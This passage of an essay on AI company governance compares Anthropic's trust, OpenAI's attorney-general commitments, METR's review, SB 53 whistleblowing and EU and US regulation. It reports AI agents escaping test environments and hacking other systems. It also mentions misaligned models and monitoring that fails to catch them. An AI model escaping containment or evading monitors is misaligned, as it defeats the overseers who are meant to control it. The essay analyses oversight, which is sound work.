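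The trust is itself a small safety body, so its members can fall out too. Four trustees can split two against two. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely, and the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. If a trustee annoys her colleagues, they might not reappoint her.

They must also notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because of the trust's power and has used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. As a result, a manager helps choose directors, even though the trust's power was meant to keep the board independent of management.

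### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023, Anthropic expected to make most changes to its Long-Term Benefit Trust with the trustees' agreement. But because the trust was an experiment, the company also included "failsafe" provisions letting large enough supermajorities of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. It did not disclose the percentages required, but said they would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

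Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic says employees other than the founders get a special class of shares that can vote only on limited matters. Needing the employees' support is a safeguard if they distrust the founders. But in November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's staff did the same in a fight with the trust, they might win by voting, without having to threaten to leave.

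Harvard researchers who compared the AI companies with Ben & Jerry's prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust, Fortune (2026) reports. Trustees can become foolish or spiteful like anyone else, and a trust that nobody could end would have no check. But the people best placed to remove bad trustees are also the people the trust would have to restrain.

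Anthropic also planned for a quarrel among the founders. If most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shares. For example, if ordinary shareholders split 60–40 over a candidate for one of the three general seats, the founders' 50.1% would split the same way, and the ordinary shareholders' choice would win. The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days. After that, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms.

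### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

State governments provide part of the outside check on OpenAI. Attorneys general oversee charities in their states, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object when it reorganized its business in October 2025. They agreed not to, provided that the non-profit foundation kept control of the commercial company's board and that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee had explicit authority to demand changes to safety procedures or halt a release.

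Stokel-Walker explains that the committee can halt a model even if it meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. This helps when people distrust each other, because a member who doubts the test results does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the commercial company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a director had done so.

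The overlap between OpenAI's two boards weakens this check, because a director who has approved a release on one board is unlikely to object to it on the other. Two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only on the foundation's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Christiano joined in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Jennings's conditions had given OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who were not on the commercial board, and Christiano's appointment came about a month before the deadline.

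Christiano can hear what the commercial directors hear without having to defend their decisions. But if they are given a misleading summary, he gets the same one, so his seat on the safety committee helps only if he can also see the underlying results.

Another problem is that the foundation owns 26% of the commercial company, so delaying a profitable model could reduce what it has to spend on charity. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." But she thought the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly giving out grants.

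There seems to be no publicly known case of the committee ordering a halt. OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after failed safety tests, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the committee demanded that, advised it or heard about it later. The committee's power to order a halt could also influence decisions without being used, if executives hold back models they expect the committee to reject. Aprill complains that these companies have to publish so little that outsiders can't judge how well they are governed.

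OpenAI can't lawfully ignore the agreement, but it can try to change it. If OpenAI's structure puts investors off, one skeptic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general for new terms. Both attorneys general are elected politicians, and their successors may care less about AI or more about keeping a large employer happy.

### When both checks fail together

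Suppose a board has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem, and a trust above it, with five part-time trustees, also has a 20% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, a large improvement over the board alone.

But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the two bodies rely on the same briefing in half of all cases, so that either both miss the problem or neither does, and investigate separately in the other half. Both then fail 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% of the time, three times as often as if they were always independent. For two bodies with the same failure rate, this is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between their failures.

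| Correlation between failures | Both fail | Share of the board's failures that the trust catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

Nobody knows the correlation for a real company, but some arrangements clearly raise it. The most obvious is shared members, since a director brings the same opinions to both meetings. Shared information can be just as bad, as when two signatories rely on the same incomplete draft.

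Having the same appointer has a weaker effect, because people chosen by the same person can still disagree. But someone who prefers agreeable directors will probably prefer agreeable trustees too. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees have chosen their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when it announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment. The trustees have no financial stake, which removes at least one reason they might share with directors for ignoring problems.

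A mediocre outsider may also be more useful than a good insider. Suppose the board fails 20% of the time. If a second body fails 40% of the time but its failures are independent of the board's, both fail only 8% of the time. If the second body fails only 20% of the time but its failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the board's, both fail 12% of the time. So it can make sense to choose a reviewer who knows less about the company, as long as she gets her facts from different sources than the board does.

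### What METR could see

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had claimed in the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. This is much less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic is trying hard to make its models more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

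Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a test would catch this 90% of the time without raising false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%, or to about 5% if the test would catch misalignment only half the time. In both cases the company can truthfully report that it found no problem, so a board needs to ask how likely the test was to find one if there was one.

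METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is a good argument for letting reviewers see confidential material, because a careful reader of the public report would have been too optimistic. But the public has to take METR's word for what the examples show. Anthropic deserves some credit for sharing evidence that made it look worse, although nobody outside the company can be sure that it shared everything.

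Anthropic can ignore METR's conclusions. A review can't stop a release, so its practical value depends on whether someone with power reads it and acts. That could be the trust, which can request such reviews itself, or a divided board. Ruth and Daniel may both believe METR even if they no longer believe each other, especially if they agreed to use it before they knew what it would find.

Experts in this field tend to know each other, which limits how independent even an outside reviewer can be. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. He was also one of Anthropic's first trustees and now helps oversee OpenAI. These ties don't suggest that METR went easy on Anthropic, and its review doesn't read as lenient, but people who learned from each other may overlook the same things.

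### Employees who report to the state

An employee who saw the tests can tell an outsider something the chief executive left out. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, bars AI companies from retaliating against some employees who report problems. The protection covers reports of a violation of the law, or of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company.

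The law also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with the accused. Directors therefore get some bad news that the chief executive did not choose to pass on, which is roughly the purpose of an information right.

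A quarter is a long time in this industry, though. If a tester reports a problem three weeks before a launch, the directors could hear about it two months after the model comes out. She may do better to contact the attorney general directly, but she must be willing to accuse her employer to the state.

The protection is narrow in other ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer from another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. "Catastrophic" also has a high threshold, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Someone who merely thinks the safety culture is getting worse may have nothing specific enough to report. The protection also doesn't cover telling a journalist, which is how David Robinson made his concerns about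 OpenAI public.

If an employer retaliates, the employee can sue, and the company may have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This protection is valuable, but she could still spend years in court while former colleagues avoid her. Any shares she holds will also be worth less if the report harms the company.

The attorney general can ignore her too. Even if he takes up a case, the civil penalty for breaking the law's transparency and incident-reporting rules is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, so it would probably worry more about the bad publicity than the fine.

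Besides relying on employees to speak up, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the company decides whether an incident has occurred, so a dishonest executive can delay the report. A whistleblower can then tell the state about incidents the company leaves out.

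### Governments that can stop a release

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion.

The Commission gets much of its information from the companies, but it can also demand documents and test models itself, so its judgment depends less on a summary that somebody wrote for the board. However, it can't easily see a model that a company uses only internally, and it may lack authority over it.

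The first test of these powers is under way. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission would have little say over the period before release, when a company's own safety bodies make many of their most important decisions.

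A company could also avoid the Commission by keeping a model out of Europe. It would lose many customers, and people elsewhere would be left with whatever protection the company's own committee provides.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's protections for employees would remain in force.

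The proposals differ in how the regulator would learn about a problem and what a company would have to wait for. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a company that stayed silent would not have permission to release its model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company might have more room to dispute whether the government had good enough reason to block its model.

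The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could watch tests and talk informally with the testers. This may be the most useful of the proposals for a safety body whose members no longer believe each other, because the evaluators could notice a missing result before anyone wrote the summary. But people who work in the same building for years make friends there, and an evaluator who hopes for a better-paid job at the company has a reason to be lenient. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, during which a large AI company releases several new models.

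### The case against outside control

Slowness is a serious weakness of nearly all these checks. No attorney general could have investigated, heard both sides and intervened in the four days between Altman's dismissal and his return. Regulators can be slow even when the law sets a deadline, as the nuclear commission was in reviewing Yucca Mountain. An outsider that has to act quickly needs a simple power it can use before it has all the facts, such as halting a release for 30 days.

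Regulators may also lack expertise. Someone who understands how an advanced model could evade a monitoring system can earn far more at an AI company than in a government office. Governments do attract such people, as the US did with Christiano, but may not keep them. An inexperienced regulator could demand tests that look impressive but measure the wrong thing, or rely on the company to interpret its own results. In that case, the regulator's failures would be correlated with the company's after all.

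Adding checks also stops more safe models. If two bodies can each veto a release, and each wrongly halts 5% of safe models independently of the other, a company will lose or delay nearly 10% of its safe models. At ten safe models a year, that is about one a year, compared with one every two years under a single body. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the extra check prevents. Delaying a slightly better chatbot by a few weeks seems acceptable if the alternative is a real chance of a catastrophe, but delaying a model that helps doctors could lead to deaths.

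The objection about politics is harder to answer. An agency in the Commerce Department would report to a president who might want a model for the military, or who might dislike the company that made it. President Trump has already fired a nuclear commissioner, who was supposed to have more independence than an ordinary official. Companies would lobby the regulator too, and the department's main job is to help American business. A safety official there could face pressure from both the company and her own boss to approve a dangerous model.

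Giving one outside body all the power is risky because that body may come under political pressure. A president can pressure a federal regulator but has less influence over the European Commission, and neither the president nor the Commission can easily stop a tester in San Francisco from calling California's attorney general. That doesn't make company boards a better choice, since they answer to people who profit from a release.
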